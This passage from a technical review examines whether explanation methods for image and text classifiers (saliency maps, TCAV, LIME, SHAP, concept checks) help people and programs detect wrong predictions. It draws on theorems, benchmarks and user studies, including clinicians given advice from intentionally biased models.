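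Adebayo and colleagues also compared the faulty and normal networks' maps of pictures without the tag, to imitate a user who doesn't suspect it. They concluded that the maps wouldn't alert anyone to the fault. Their numbers support this less clearly than their wording suggests, because the maps did differ. Except for guided backpropagation, the similarities for the tag were only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or close to weak on their own scale. However, a user has no normal network for comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests instead that some explanations may help with unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task.

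TCAV gave fewer false alarms. Its scores showed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers included these as concepts, but not reliance on the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores of faulty and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. Methods that discover concepts automatically are therefore useful here, provided that their concepts are faithful.

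### What an attribution can't guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that some of these failures don't depend on the particular network or dataset. Their theorem applies to explanation methods that meet two conditions.

- It is complete, meaning that the importances add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the average output for the baseline.
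- It is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the importance it would have if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the picture with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this. Finally, the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black picture usually does.

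An example with one feature is enough to show the problem. The baseline is 0, the feature's actual value is 2, and each model's output continues in the same direction beyond 2.

| Model | Output as the feature goes from 0 to 1 | Output as it goes from 1 to 2 | Importance | Effect of a small increase from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises from 0 to 0.5 | Rises from 0.5 to 1 | 1 | Output rises |
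| B | Rises from 0 to 1 | Stays at 1 | 1 | None |
| C | Rises from 0 to 2 | Falls from 2 to 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| D | Rises from 0 to 1 | Falls from 1 to 0 | 0 | Output falls |

Completeness requires the feature's importance to equal the model's output when the feature is 2 minus its output when the feature is 0. Models A, B and C therefore get the same importance, although they respond to a small change in three different ways. Model D gets an importance of zero, although its output depends on the feature.

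Suppose a user sees only the importance and has to decide whether the model behaves in one way near the picture or in another, for example whether its output stays flat or changes. Specificity is the user's chance of being right for the least favourable model of the first kind, and sensitivity is the same for the second kind. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

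A coin toss already reaches a total of 1. So without further assumptions, a user can't conclude from a positive importance that raising a feature would raise the score, or from a zero importance that the network ignores the feature.

This result concerns what can be guaranteed, and a particular trained network may be easier to explain than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which consisted of small images. They used each explanation method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in nearly every case. Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but were also comparable to guessing on images. The image experiments treated each pixel as a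 separate feature, which is a harder test than most real use, where people look at whole regions, but the theorem also extends to groups of features.

The theorem leaves open several possibilities. Most methods describe a linear model correctly. The gradient is also provably reliable for sufficiently small changes, although integrated gradients and SHAP are not. Model B is the function that Sundararajan and colleagues used against the gradient. Both criticisms are right, because integrated gradients explain the difference from the baseline, while the gradient explains the effect of small changes to the actual picture. Someone who asks whether the network "used" the snow could be asking about either of these.

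The surest approach is to choose a specific question and query the model directly. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 model evaluations would detect a change of more than 1% in the output, with a sensitivity above 90% and no false alarms, if the output can't change faster than the input. That is about 20 times as many evaluations as LIME typically makes. The evaluations run unattended, but the user has to suspect the watermark before testing for it.

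*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims, with a machine-checked proof, that when features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful and stable. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually correlated, so this case is common.

### Random concepts

Concept explanations allow a more direct measure of faithfulness. A program can rebuild the network's output from the concepts and their importances, and the closer the result is to the real output, the more faithful the explanation. But different teams rebuild the output differently, and Kumar and Ahuja suspected that some of the teams' measures were unsound.

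They checked the measures with three explanations whose ranking from best to worst was known in advance. The first was perfect, because they took its concept directions and importances from the weights of the network's final layer. The second kept these directions but had random importances. The third was entirely random. A sound measure should give the first a perfect score and the other two progressively worse ones.

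To score the rebuilt output $\hat p$ against the network's probabilities $p$, they used half the sum of the absolute differences, averaged over pictures:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} |p_k - \hat p_k|$$

If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the rebuilt output gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance is 0.2 out of a maximum of 1, even though both are highest for the same class.

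| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's measure | ICE's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.862 |
| Entirely random | 0.125 | 0.882 | 0.883 |

The measure from ConceptSHAP, an earlier method for discovering concepts, scored the random explanation far above the perfect one. It trains an extra network with about a million adjustable numbers to do the rebuilding, and this network can presumably recover the answer from almost any set of directions. The measure that came with ICE couldn't detect random importances because it doesn't use the importances. Only SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, passed. It multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance and adds up the results. The network's final layer works the same way, so the perfect explanation is guaranteed a perfect score. The more useful finding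 is that the other two measures failed such an easy check.

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods on photographs of objects, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Distance from the network's probabilities | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
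| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express activations as a combination of a few directions. ICE, CRAFT and CDISCO factorize the activations. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful.

HU-MCD's concepts and remainder add up exactly to the class score, so its result may seem surprising. SURF leaves out the remainder, which has no meaning a person could read. Leaving it out seems fair, since a user can't judge evidence that the explanation doesn't show.

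The benchmark is stricter than a check of single predictions needs to be. It counts errors for every class, whereas someone checking a "wolf" prediction mainly needs the explanation of "wolf". Most of the methods find the concepts for a class using only pictures of that class, so they do badly on other pictures, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge. The high agreement on the top class isn't reassuring, because the explanation with random importances also reached 97.5%. SURF applies only to a network's final layer, and the benchmark doesn't include TCAV, ConEx or U-ACE.

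### Absent and misplaced concepts

An explanation may also name a concept that isn't in the picture. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) tested this on photographs of 200 bird species with annotations for 112 concepts. It used a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which keeps most of a trained network but replaces its final layer. The new layer predicts the species from concept scores computed with concept activation vectors.

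The most important concept was present in 49.3% of the test pictures, and in 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. For one American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the most important concept was "white throat". A check that rejected every prediction whose most important concept was absent from the picture would therefore reject 44.6% of the correct predictions.

Some of these absent concepts may be real reasons for the prediction. The model multiplies each concept score by a weight, so a negative score and a negative weight together count in favour of a species. "White throat" could rank first because the bird doesn't have one. Aysel and colleagues count this as an error, and a reader who sees only the words "white throat" would misunderstand it. When concepts were ranked by score alone, the top concept was present in 84.3% of pictures, but that ranking ignores how much each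 concept affects the prediction.

They also tested whether the model found concepts in the right place. They computed a heat map for each concept and checked whether its brightest part contained the centre of the relevant body part, such as the beak or the leg.

| Share of the picture in the bright region | Top concept in the right place | Expected for a randomly placed centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
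| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

The results are only slightly better than chance. The comparison is rough because birds tend to be near the middle of a photograph and the heat maps are coarse. Many of the maps covered the whole bird, and one for "blue crown" highlighted the area around the leg.

Entangled concepts are a likely cause, since a program may detect "grey leg" from the grey back that usually goes with it. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) altered the parts of a picture that shouldn't affect a concept. They found that many concept-based models in practical use fail to ignore such changes, because they can't always tell distinct concepts apart. A conformity check for "grey leg" may therefore pass a bird whose legs are hidden, or give a different result because of the bird's back.

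### What unfaithfulness does to the check

An unfaithful explanation can hide a network's reliance on bad evidence, as when a saliency map highlights the bird but the network predicts "negative" because a watermark is missing. It can also raise a false alarm, as when a map highlights a hospital tag that the network does not use.

Let $a_c$ and $a_w$ be the shares of correct and wrong predictions that truly rest on acceptable evidence. Let $h$ be the chance that an explanation hides bad evidence and $f$ the chance of a false alarm. If these chances are the same for correct and wrong predictions, the difference between the shares that pass the check is

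$$(a_c - a_w)(1 - f - h)$$

Suppose 90% of correct predictions and 40% of wrong ones rest on acceptable evidence. If the explanations are faithful, the check detects failures with an AUROC of 0.75. If $f$ and $h$ are both 0.3, 66% of correct predictions and 46% of wrong ones pass, and the AUROC falls to 0.60. If $f$ and $h$ add up to 1, the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. A user of integrated gradients or SHAP can't rule this out without knowing more about the model, according to Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

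In practice, the mistakes may well depend on the picture. If a map mostly traces outlines, the maps for a husky in snow and a wolf in snow will both show an animal. Both predictions will pass the check, as will nearly all others, so the check won't improve accuracy. But if wrong answers tend to come with scattered maps, the check can still find errors, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the random punctuation marks. A user could then reasonably reject a prediction with a scattered map, but couldn't learn from the highlighted pixels why it was wrong.

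## Whether people who read explanations catch errors

Even a faithful explanation helps only if the person reading it can tell acceptable evidence from unacceptable evidence, which is premise 2. Researchers have tested readers on three tasks:

- noticing that a model is unreliable in general
- predicting what a model will output
- noticing that a particular prediction is wrong

Someone who can predict a model's output can't necessarily tell when that output is wrong. If they know that the wolf classifier relies on snow, they can predict that it will label any snowy picture "wolf". But to know that a particular "wolf" label is wrong, they also have to recognize that the animal is a husky, and recognizing that is enough without the explanation.

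### Noticing that a model is unreliable

The wolf classifier's explanations exposed its flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues first showed the ten predictions without explanations to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

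| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from seeing the same pictures twice. That probably doesn't explain much of it, since at least 13 of the 15 students who had missed the snow named it the second time. A bigger limitation is that every student judged a bad classifier, so the study can't show whether explanations would also have lowered their trust in a good one.

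Another of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, which partly fills this gap, asked crowd workers to choose between the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" and a version trained with many such words removed. The second version was less accurate on held-out posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but more accurate on web pages (69.0% against 57.3%), so a developer who looked only at test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. Workers who compared LIME's explanations side by side were good at picking the better one, especially when SP-LIME selected the posts.

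After the crowd workers spent three rounds removing unsuitable words, just under 11 minutes of work in total, the worse classifier did much better on the web pages. The workers needed only basic knowledge of religion, and each word they removed affected every later prediction.

### Captions, tags and a language model as the reader

People do worse when the cue is harder to see in the explanation. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption at the bottom. The networks' training sets differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, the network was using the object.

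Fifty crowd workers then judged two of these networks from saliency maps. Each worker saw one network and did six tasks, covering the three classes and two kinds of map, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their maps and rated the importance of the object and the caption, each out of ten. Workers correctly rated the one that mattered more as more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. With 300 judgements in total, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way.

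Workers were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so they couldn't have improved their results much by trusting only the judgements they felt sure of.

Later accounts of this experiment differ from the original paper. In the original, 52% is the share of judgements from saliency maps that identified the right model, but Yeh and colleagues report it as the share of users who did. The original compares TCAV scores directly with the networks' accuracy and doesn't report showing them to the workers, but Yeh and colleagues write that users given the scores were almost always right.

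In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) give a reason to doubt that TCAV scores would make the task easy. They trained networks on pictures of the same three classes, some tagged with a letter in a coloured square. For networks that had learned from tagged pictures, TCAV gave high scores to both the object and the tag, even when accuracy on wrongly tagged pictures showed that one mattered much more. A reader couldn't have told from the scores which mattered more.

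Their own method, Visual-TCAV, uses concept activation vectors to map where a network detects a concept in a picture and to estimate how much the concept contributes to the class score. To test it, they replaced the crowd workers with GPT-5, a language model that can also read images. GPT-5 saw explanations of 60 pictures for each of two networks. One network was trained on pictures without tags and relied on the object, and the other was trained on pictures that all had tags and relied on the tag. GPT-5 had to say whether the object or the tag was more important, and "don't know" counted as wrong.

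| Explanation | Correct, cucumbers | Correct, taxis | Correct overall | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-TCAV | 96.7% | 100% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 60.0% | 83.3% | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 80.0% | 65.8% | 0% |

The comparison favours Visual-TCAV because GPT-5 got separate Visual-TCAV explanations for the object and the tag, each with a number, so it could answer by picking the larger. With the other methods, it got a single heat map. When it did answer from Grad-CAM, it was right 84% of the time.

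The test also left out zebras. The network trained with tags on every picture recognised zebras by the absence of the other two tags. As with the missing watermark, a heat map can't show this.

A high score from GPT-5 shows that the explanation contains the answer in a form a program can extract, but people might not find it, or might not look for it when a prediction seems plausible. A low score is harder to interpret, because GPT-5 may be bad at reading heat maps. GPT-5 only had to say which cue the network used, whereas someone checking a prediction must also decide whether that cue is acceptable.

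### Predicting what a model will output

Someone who can predict a model's mistakes knows when to overrule it. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tested this with a network that sorts Boston housing data into low, medium and high prices. Their 46 participants had experience in machine learning or data science; 24 saw explanations from LIME and 22 from SHAP.

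Participants studied three predictions with their explanations, one for each price class, and then guessed the network's output for two new cases. The network got both cases wrong. Participants later saw explanations of right and wrong predictions near the network's decision boundary, and guessed again for the same two cases.

| Correct guesses of the network's output | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
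| After the first explanations | 20 of 48 (42%) | 15 of 44 (34%) |
| After the extra explanations | 31 of 48 (65%) | 23 of 44 (52%) |

Guessing among three classes would be right a third of the time, so the first explanations helped little. The extra explanations seem to have helped a lot. The number of participants who gave both the true class and the network's wrong answer rose from 4 to 15 with LIME and from 7 to 12 with SHAP.

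This is one of the more encouraging results, but participants had already attempted the same cases once, and no group saw the extra examples without explanations. One participant said they ignored the explanations and compared each new case with the labelled examples, a strategy that could produce the same improvement.

The study also gave participants no way to judge whether a feature was acceptable evidence for a house price, because Jalali and colleagues renamed the features F1 to F5. They did this because participants in a trial run who saw names such as "crime rate" relied on their own ideas about house prices instead of reading the explanation. The renaming was sensible for measuring whether people can read LIME and SHAP.

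In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (2021), Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues showed participants a picture of an animal with four saliency maps, one for each of the network's top four classes, and asked them to pick the map for the true class. Participants chose correctly 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM, 31.7% with gradient saliency and 22.2% with integrated gradients, compared with 25% for random guessing. Each survey had only 20 to 25 respondents, so small differences mean little, but even with the best method people were wrong more often than right. Participants presumably recognised the animals, so their difficulty was in telling what a map for a class such as "panda" should look like.

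### Accepting right and wrong predictions alike

The LIME paper also tests trust in single predictions, using simulated users. Ribeiro and colleagues declared a random quarter of the words in product reviews untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when they removed those words. The simulated users recognised every untrustworthy word and had to identify the untrustworthy predictions from the explanations. They did better with LIME than with three alternatives. This is useful evidence about faithfulness, but Ribeiro and colleagues assumed premise 2, and a prediction that is untrustworthy in this sense can still be correct.

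Explanations may make real users more willing to accept any prediction, right or wrong. Accepting wrong predictions is called overreliance, and it is easy to miss because accepting more predictions can raise overall accuracy. Suppose people choose between two labels and accept 70% of a model's right predictions and 50% of its wrong ones. If explanations raise both rates by 15 percentage points, to 85% and 65%, people are no better at detecting failures, and their judgement has an AUROC of 0.60 both times. But they make more correct decisions if the model is right more than half the time.

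| Right predictions out of 100 | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 66 | 75 |
| 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 54 | 45 |

In a study that uses only an accurate model, this would count as a success for explanations. Researchers need to report separately how often people accept right predictions and how often they accept wrong ones, or include a model that is often wrong.

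In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues counted separately how often people accepted right and wrong advice from a model about as accurate as they were. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. The advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

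*HIVE* (2022), by Kim, Meister and colleagues, found much the same for image classifiers. Participants tended to believe predictions that came with explanations, even when the predictions were wrong, and the explanations weren't distinct enough to help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. The study covered Grad-CAM and models with built-in explanations that compare parts of a picture with stored examples.

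In a second survey, Samuel and colleagues showed people images of animals that a network had misclassified, along with the saliency maps for the true and predicted classes, and asked whether the maps justified the mistake. Average ratings for the nine methods ranged from 3.11 to 3.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Samuel and colleagues count a higher rating as greater reliability. That makes sense for a developer who wants to know why a network confused two animals, but a map that makes a wrong label look reasonable is a hazard for a user deciding whether to accept that label.

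*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, gives its top ranking for rigor to a study that randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. People who saw altered images showing what would change the prediction scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than people who saw LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. These measures don't show whether people caught more errors.

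### Clinicians and biased advice

In the most direct test of premise 2, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A model gave its own assessment of each patient. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the chest radiograph showing what the assessment relied on.

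Some of the models were biased on purpose. One predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. The explanations therefore showed the irrelevant evidence to trained readers. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without a model. The table shows how their accuracy changed.

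| Advice | Change without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

Healthcare Dive reports that heat maps raised clinicians' accuracy with the biased model by 2.3 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even if that gain is real, it recovers only a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased model, and a clinician who ignored the model would have lost none. According to a University of Michigan caption, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the heat map highlighted only irrelevant features outside the lungs.

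Accuracy under the biased model was slightly higher with heat maps than without, so these results don't show that the explanations caused overreliance. The harm came from the model's advice, and the heat maps didn't undo it. Jabbour, quoted by Malcom and Smith, says the problem is that the clinician has to understand what the explanation means. A doctor may see bright vertebrae and assume that the software is imprecise, or may not know that a model can learn a patient's age from bones. Training might help, and the experiment doesn't rule that out.

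Nearly all the students in the wolf study noticed that the classifier was using snow. This doesn't contradict the clinicians' results, because the students knew about machine learning, saw ten explanations of one classifier together, and were asked how it worked, while the clinicians were diagnosing patients. A user who checks predictions one at a time is in the same position as the clinicians.

### What the reading adds to the advice

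Much of the benefit that studies attribute to explained advice seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation. In one experiment in the systematic review, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans three times, in a fixed order: alone (82.5% accuracy), with a model's prediction (87.7%), and with the prediction plus a SmoothGrad map (88.5%). The gain from adding the map wasn't statistically significant, even though the maps had the advantage of a third look at each scan.

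*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a much larger improvement. Its 121 participants detected about 60% of the ill patients with a model's advice, against 10% with a standard clinical rule. One group saw how much each feature contributed to the advice, another saw similar examples, and a third saw only how well the model performs in general. All three groups detected between 60% and 62%, so the general performance information, which is the same for every patient and takes no time to interpret, helped about as much as an explanation of each case.

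If the neurosurgeons' gain of 0.8 percentage points is real, a surgeon has to read 125 maps for each additional correct diagnosis. This would take roughly 46 minutes at 22 seconds per map, the time that Ribeiro and colleagues' crowd workers spent on an explanation.

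## Predictions that match automatically defined concepts

If readers often miss bad evidence, a program might judge it instead. Nanda and colleagues built a check that runs without human involvement. They object that TCAV, LIME and saliency maps require someone to annotate the inputs, parts of the model or both. Their alternative, machine-checkable concepts, needs only the class labels already in the training data.

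### A concept for every pair of classes

Nanda and colleagues treat a concept as a feature that some classes have and others lack. For example, cats and dogs have paws, but zebras don't. People don't have to specify the concepts, because a program creates one for each group of classes and defines it as whatever the pictures in that group share. The concept for cats and dogs could be paws, the absence of stripes or some mixture of features that has no name.

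With $K$ classes there are $2^K - 1$ such groups, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 classes. The main experiments therefore use only groups of two, which gives

$$M = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

concepts. Ten classes have 45 concepts, and each class belongs to nine of them. A hundred classes have 4,950, with 99 per class. (The paper prints 4,095, presumably by mistake, since its own formula gives 4,950.)

To detect the concepts, Nanda and colleagues add one layer to a trained network and train only that layer. It takes the same activations as input as the layer that predicts the class. Every picture of a dog, for example, is a positive example for the nine concepts that include dogs and a negative example for the other 36. The new layer gives each concept a probability, and a concept counts as detected if its probability is above 0.5.

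The check then compares the detected concepts $\hat c_i$ with the concepts $c_i(\hat y)$ expected for the predicted class $\hat y$. It accepts the prediction if the share that match reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\frac{\#\{i : \hat c_i = c_i(\hat y)\}}{M} \ge t$$

With three classes, the expected patterns are:

| Class | Cat/dog | Cat/zebra | Dog/zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dog | Yes | No | Yes |
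| Zebra | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the network predicts "dog" and the new layer detects only cat/dog. Two of the three concepts match the pattern for a dog, so the prediction passes at a threshold of 0.6 but fails at 1. If the layer detects cat/dog and cat/zebra, which is the pattern for a cat, only one concept matches the pattern for a dog.

### Strict and lax thresholds

Nanda and colleagues chose thresholds that would accept a reasonably large share of predictions. For ten classes they set $t$ to 1, so the layer has to detect all nine expected concepts and none of the other 36. This is hard even for good detectors. If each of the 45 detectors were right 99% of the time and their errors were independent, all 45 would be right on only 64% of pictures ($0.99^{45}$). For all 45 to be right on 91% of pictures, each would have to be right 99.8% of the time.

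*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the same problem with concept detectors for artificial number puzzles, each with 81 cells and 27 constraints. When the pictures were sharp, the detectors classified 97.5% of the constraints correctly, but a quarter of the puzzles had at least one error. With blurrier pictures, accuracy was 92.3% and more than half of the puzzles had an error. Independent errors would have affected more puzzles, but these errors cluster because one misread digit can cause errors in up to three constraints.

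For 100 classes, Nanda and colleagues set the threshold to 0.98. This sounds nearly as strict, but it is extremely lax. Suppose the layer detects $n$ of the 99 expected concepts and $m$ unexpected ones. It is then wrong about $(99 - n) + m$ concepts, and the threshold allows 2% of 4,950, which is 99. The prediction therefore passes whenever

$$n \ge m$$

A picture passes if the layer detects no concepts in it, whatever class the network predicts. This could easily happen, because each concept is present in only about 2% of the training pictures, so a detector will tend to output "absent" when the evidence is unclear. The study doesn't report how often this happened.

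### How many errors pass

Nanda and colleagues tested the check on three datasets of small pictures, each with 10,000 test pictures. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, Fashion-MNIST has ten classes of clothing and accessories, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes. Coverage is in brackets.

| Dataset | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy of accepted predictions | Accuracy of rejected predictions |
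|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.93 (0.91) | 0.48 (0.09) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.92 | 0.99 (0.70) | 0.77 (0.30) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.59 | 0.65 (0.84) | 0.30 (0.16) |

Accepted predictions are clearly more accurate than rejected ones on all three datasets. But the accuracy figures make the check look better at finding errors than it is. On CIFAR-10 it accepts 9,100 of the 10,000 predictions, and 7% of these, or about 640, are wrong. It rejects 900, of which about 470 are wrong and 430 are right. More errors therefore pass the check than fail it. The same arithmetic for the other datasets gives:

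| Out of 10,000 predictions | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 8,460 | 6,930 | 5,460 |
| Wrong and accepted | 640 | 70 | 2,940 |
| Wrong and rejected | 470 | 690 | 1,120 |
| Right and rejected | 430 | 2,310 | 480 |
| Share of errors caught | 42% | 91% | 28% |
| Failure-detection AUROC of the pass or fail | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

These counts are approximate because the published figures are rounded. For CIFAR-10, an appendix directly reports that 6.6% of the test pictures, or 660, were misclassified but accepted. For Fashion-MNIST, the rounded accuracy of 0.99 is consistent with 35 to 105 accepted errors.

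The check catches nearly all the errors on Fashion-MNIST, but it rejects almost a third of the predictions, and three-quarters of those are right. A reviewer would have to look at more than four rejected predictions for each error found, compared with about two on CIFAR-10. The check is weakest on CIFAR-100, where the classifier is least accurate and more than a third of the predictions the check accepts are wrong.

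Using more concepts made little difference. With one concept for every group of three classes, 120 in all, accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 predictions rose from 0.93 to 0.94 and coverage fell from 0.91 to 0.89. Based on the rounded figures, this version catches about 70 more errors but rejects about 130 more correct predictions. A stricter threshold would have a similar effect.

The check takes no human labour, but someone still has to deal with the predictions it rejects. In *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024), when the model abstains, a person confirms whether particular concepts are present, and the model predicts again with the corrected values. In the number puzzles of *Measuring What Matters*, correcting concepts this way saved the most work when a person made three corrections per deferred board on the sharper pictures. Having a person verify every concept saved less work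 than making no corrections.

### Confidence at the same coverage

Nanda and colleagues also compared their check with the network's confidence, which they calibrated by temperature scaling, a method that divides every class score by the same constant before the softmax. They accepted the most confident predictions, choosing the cut-off so that both methods accepted the same share. The accepted predictions were about equally accurate with either method, and other cut-offs gave similar results. The comparison appears as a chart without exact figures, so either method could have a small advantage.

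This is the study's most important result for anyone deciding whether to use the check on ordinary pictures. The comparison is fair because matching the coverage removes the disadvantage that a pass-or-fail check has in AUROC. Nanda and colleagues correctly call their check's accuracy competitive, but confidence achieves the same accuracy without an extra layer.

Given this result, the concepts could be useful only if they catch errors that confidence misses. If each check caught 470 of the CIFAR-10 errors, the two together could catch anywhere from 470 to 940, depending on how many errors both caught. The study doesn't report how much the sets of rejected predictions overlap or whether a combined score does better than confidence alone, so it doesn't settle premise 4.

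### Pictures that people also find hard

Nanda and colleagues suspected that the check rejects pictures that are intrinsically difficult. They showed 344 CIFAR-10 pictures to crowd workers for one second each and asked them to choose among the ten classes. Adjusted for how common each kind of picture is, the workers' accuracy was 91.25% on pictures that passed the check and 83.19% on those that failed. Workers also disagreed more about the rejected pictures.

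The breakdown by correctness makes this less impressive.

| Pictures | Accuracy of the workers |
|---|---|
| Network right, prediction accepted | 91.8% |
| Network wrong, prediction accepted | 83.7% |
| Prediction rejected, fewer than 6 concepts detected | 83.1% |
| Prediction rejected, 6 to 12 concepts detected | 82.9% |
| Prediction rejected, more than 12 concepts detected | 84.7% |

When the check accepted a wrong prediction, people found the picture about as hard as the ones it rejected. The check therefore finds some hard pictures but misses many others. The average of 91.25% does not show the missed ones, because most accepted predictions are right.

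Nanda and colleagues also suggest that the number of detected concepts can help explain an error. When fewer than six are detected, the picture may be too unclear to show any class well, and people tended to disagree most about such pictures. But of the 10,000 test pictures, roughly 880 failed the check, and only 72 of those had fewer than six detected concepts. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts explain only some of the errors.

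For everyday objects, people can label the rejected pictures themselves. If workers were right on 83% of the 900 rejected CIFAR-10 pictures, overall accuracy would rise from 89% to about 92%. The survey took each worker a little under 25 minutes for up to 70 pictures, or roughly 20 seconds per picture, so labeling all 900 would take about five hours. A worker could therefore label a picture in about the time Ribeiro and colleagues' workers spent reading one LIME explanation. Rejecting the 900 least confident predictions instead should give a similar gain.

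### Deliberately altered pictures

The check does have an advantage over confidence when someone alters pictures to cause errors. On CIFAR-10 it rejected at least 98% of the pictures altered by three of the four attacks, but only 41% of those altered by the fourth. On Fashion-MNIST it rejected at least 99% for every attack. On CIFAR-100 it rejected only 45% to 50%, and the lax threshold may be part of the reason.

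Changing a picture enough to fool both the classifier and the check took much larger alterations.

| Average size of the alteration needed | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| To change the label only | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| To change the label and pass the confidence check | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| To change the label and pass the concept check | 5.31 | 3.16 |

People could tell whether a picture had been altered 85% of the time when it was altered to pass the concept check, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance, when only the label was attacked. These results are a good reason to consider the check where tampering is a concern, but they don't show that it is better than the classifier's confidence at finding errors on ordinary pictures.

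### Two readings of the same features

The main objection to the method is that its concepts contain no information beyond the class label. Every picture of a dog gets the same nine concepts, whether or not the dog's paws are visible. The detectors can therefore match these labels by recognising dogs, without learning about paws in particular.

The choice of pairs makes this likely. CIFAR-10's concepts include dog/truck and dog/airplane, and dogs and trucks share no obvious feature that cats and automobiles lack. Nanda and colleagues expected detectors for such meaningless pairs to be inaccurate and suggested dropping them. Yet for 91% of the pictures, the layer detected all nine expected concepts and no others, so the dog/truck detector must usually have responded to dogs. The simplest explanation is that it learned to detect whether a picture shows either a dog or a truck.

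Nanda and colleagues note that a concept belonging to a single class may be redundant and can safely be left out. But concepts shared by two classes can identify the class just as precisely when combined. If cat/dog and dog/truck are both present, the class must be "dog". The complete pattern of concepts is therefore equivalent to a class label, and the check compares the network's prediction with a second prediction computed from the same activations.

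This closely resembles an older technique, error-correcting output codes. Dietterich and Bakiri (1995), in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, give each class a string of zeros and ones and train a classifier to predict each digit. They then choose the class whose string is closest to the predicted digits. The patterns of pairs form such a code. For ten classes, any two patterns differ in 16 of the 45 places, because each class has eight concepts that the other lacks. A program that chose the closest pattern would therefore still find the right class if up to seven detectors were wrong. Nanda and colleagues instead use the same kind of code to reject a prediction if even one detector's output does not match it.

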